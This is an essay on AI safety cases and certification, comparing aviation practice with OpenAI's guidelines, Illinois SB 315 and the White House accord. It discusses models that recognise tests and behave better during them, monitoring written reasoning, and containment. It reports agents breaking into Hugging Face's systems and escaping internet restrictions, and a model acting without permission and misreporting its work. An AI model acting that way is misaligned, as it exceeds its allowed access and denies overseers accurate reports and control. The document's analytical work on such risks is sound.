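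The requirement "The draft must not mislead a tired mechanic" can't be written as an inequality, so the engineer has to judge whether a draft meets it. Most of the important constraints on a general-purpose model are of this kind. For example, whether chemistry advice is dangerous depends on who asked for it and what they do next.

The airline can draw test cases from its own past repairs. About 3,000 varied drafts without a dangerous error would support a claim that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains one, and an engineer could judge them in 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. A general-purpose model has no equivalent sample, because people keep finding new uses for it. Some users also search for requests that make it fail. A fault that affects one request in a billion hardly matters if requests arrive at random, but becomes serious if somebody can find that request and publish it.

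To keep the model fixed, the airline must freeze its weights, the standing instructions that precede each request, and the documents the model consults. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the airline would also switch off this randomness. An agent that keeps notes from one job for the next is harder to freeze, because its behaviour changes even when its weights don't, much as a network's does when it learns in flight.

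The drafting model can harm an aircraft only if an engineer approves a bad draft and a mechanic follows it, so hazard analysis can trace a wrong torque to a loose bolt. An agent with internet access can cause harm in places no analyst thought to include. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts. OpenAI later withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even if that might be unsafe. The airline can make its model's effects traceable again by giving it no tools and letting it write only to the engineer's queue.

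The engineer's approval protects the aircraft only if she notices mistakes, and after 500 good drafts she may start to skim. The airline can have her look up the critical values before she sees the draft. It can also give her some drafts that contain the kinds of errors the model makes, and count how many she catches.

### When the model recognises a test

All the failure-rate calculations assume that tests are a sample of operation. For the collision-avoidance networks, this depends on how well the simulator matches real operation, because their five input numbers don't show whether an encounter is real. A language model's input may contain many signs that it is a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously tidy problem. If the model has learnt to distinguish tests from real work, it may behave differently in the two.

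Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut in a share p of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of the tests. Only the other tests can reveal the fault, so the number of clean tests needed for 95% confidence rises from 3/p to:

```
n ≈ 3 / ( (1 − r) × p )
```

A model that takes the shortcut in 1% of real jobs would almost never pass 3,000 tests that it couldn't distinguish from real jobs. If it recognises 90% of the tests and avoids the shortcut in those, it passes all 3,000 about 5% of the time. If it recognises 99%, it passes about 74% of the time. The developer would then claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, when the real rate is ten times that. Running more tests can compensate if the developer knows what share of them the model recognises, unless it recognises all of them, but the developer can't work out that share from the test results.

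A failed test also becomes harder to interpret, because a model that treats a scenario as fiction may act in ways it wouldn't if real people were affected.

OpenAI's training guidelines call for tracking whether a model notices that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, according to a summary by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. One way to do that is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves this out. The method therefore works only if the written reasoning includes the thoughts that affect the model's behaviour.

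Tests still find faults. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal tests, partly because it wasn't always honest about what it had done. A bad result like this is good evidence of a problem, but if a model can recognise tests, a clean result is weaker evidence that it has none.

For the maintenance model, the airline can largely avoid the difficulty. It could send every real defect report to the model for three months while engineers continued to write the instructions themselves, then compare the model's instructions with theirs. Because the requests would be real, they would contain no sign of a test. This doesn't work as well for an agent, because testing it safely requires simulating the effects of its actions, and flaws in the simulation may reveal that it is being tested.

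### Safety cases for training runs

Developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have begun to use the language of certification. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and from there to the public.

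Unlike an aircraft's, a safety case of this kind has to show that training the model won't cause harm, for instance through an agent escaping from its test environment. It doesn't show that the finished model is safe for a particular job, such as writing maintenance instructions.

Under the guidelines, the case should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. This is a more organised version of the defeaters that safety engineers add to their cases. The head of research (or a vice-president of research), the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause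 every affected run.

Containment is the part most like ordinary safety engineering. Engineers can check the constraint that no connection from the training computers reaches the internet, and they can trace the effect of a breach. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Even this constraint is hard to maintain. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

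Claims about the model's own behaviour are much harder to support. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine these claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
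- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The list combines process and product evidence, as AMLAS does, and it shows where the argument is vulnerable. If the model can recognise tests, that undermines the claim about tests. Seeing no attempts during internal use is weak evidence unless the claim that monitors would have detected them also holds.

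Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi approves of the choice of assessors but objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and that they have much less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised. An authority that certifies an aircraft can investigate questions that the applicant hasn't agreed to.

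### Illinois and the White House

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts, and must judge whether the developer is in "substantial compliance", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

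The audit is largely process evidence. If a developer promises monthly tests in its framework and runs them, an auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, even if the tests would miss the most dangerous faults. No one has to approve a model before release, but the developer must publish a report on the model's risks by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

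The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the one-page document is voluntary and creates no penalties, supervising agency or government certification process. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test.

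| | Defined criteria | Independent judge | Power to refuse | Duty to reassess after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Safety rules, with a method of compliance agreed with the authority | FAA or EASA | Yes | Yes, to the extent that the change affects the evidence |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Topics and procedures that a case should cover | No; senior staff decide, though outsiders may examine the evidence | Yes, but it belongs to the company's own managers | Pause if a new problem may invalidate the case |
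| Illinois SB 315 | The law's duties and the developer's own framework | Yes, for the audit | No approval before release; the attorney general can enforce the law | New report for a substantially modified model; yearly audit |
| White House accord | Left for the companies to develop | Outside auditor or evaluator | None | None stated; companies monitor models in training and use |

Illinois provides for an independent reviewer but doesn't let that reviewer refuse approval. OpenAI gives that power to people who aren't independent. An independent reviewer who could refuse approval would still have no agreed level of acceptable risk to apply.

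Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may try to fill that gap themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are planning a standards body without government oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* says the body would also accredit auditors, but its founders haven't decided whether it should run tests itself. Private bodies also write aviation standards, but the FAA and EASA decide whether to accept them.

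### Does the safety case transfer?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for borrowing the practice. Developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do so. A written argument gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. Readers of Apollo's written claims, for instance, can see that the claim about internal use depends on detection, which they could miss in a long report of test scores.

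The objection is that the term "safety case" implies more assurance than the contents can support. People associate safety cases with nuclear power stations and railways, where engineers know most of the ways things can go wrong. Toner says there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, and that the companies are improvising. Thezvi calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about relying on lists of known risks. Specialists in safety cases are also dissatisfied. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out to rethink the foundations of frontier safety cases, and Habli is one of the researchers who defended safety cases against their critics in other industries.

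The main difficulty is that a safety case applies to a specific context, and a general-purpose model is sold for contexts that nobody has listed. Safety cases therefore work best for narrower claims, such as "this training run can't reach the internet" or "this model can only choose among approved repairs". A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe in general would do better to publish the evidence and its gaps under a more modest name than "safety case".

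### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A safety specification defines what must not happen, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

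The truck's safety bag is a small example. The specification is that the truck must not hit an obstacle, the world model is the stopping formula with its delay and deceleration, and the verification takes a few lines of algebra. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, overestimating them where possible, but it can leave out the rest. Assuming a deceleration of 1 m/s² would cover the oily surface on which the original safety bag failed, but the truck would have to drive more slowly.

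For a general-purpose model, both the specification and the world model are obstacles. Nobody can yet write "does no serious harm" in a form that a program can check, and a world model for a system that talks to people would have to predict what they do with its answers. A wrong world model can also make a strong proof nearly worthless. Let b be the proved limit on the probability of harm, and c the assessor's probability that the world model covers everything relevant. In the worst case, any gap in the world model leads to harm, so the assessor can only claim:

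```
probability of harm ≤ c × b + (1 − c)
```

With b = 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.99, the limit is about 1%. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from doubt about the world model.

The proposal is more practical when the guarantee covers something smaller than the language model. The airline could prove that its checking program never passes a torque that differs from the manual, whatever the language model writes. The world model would then be little more than the manual and the list of fasteners, which engineers can inspect line by line.
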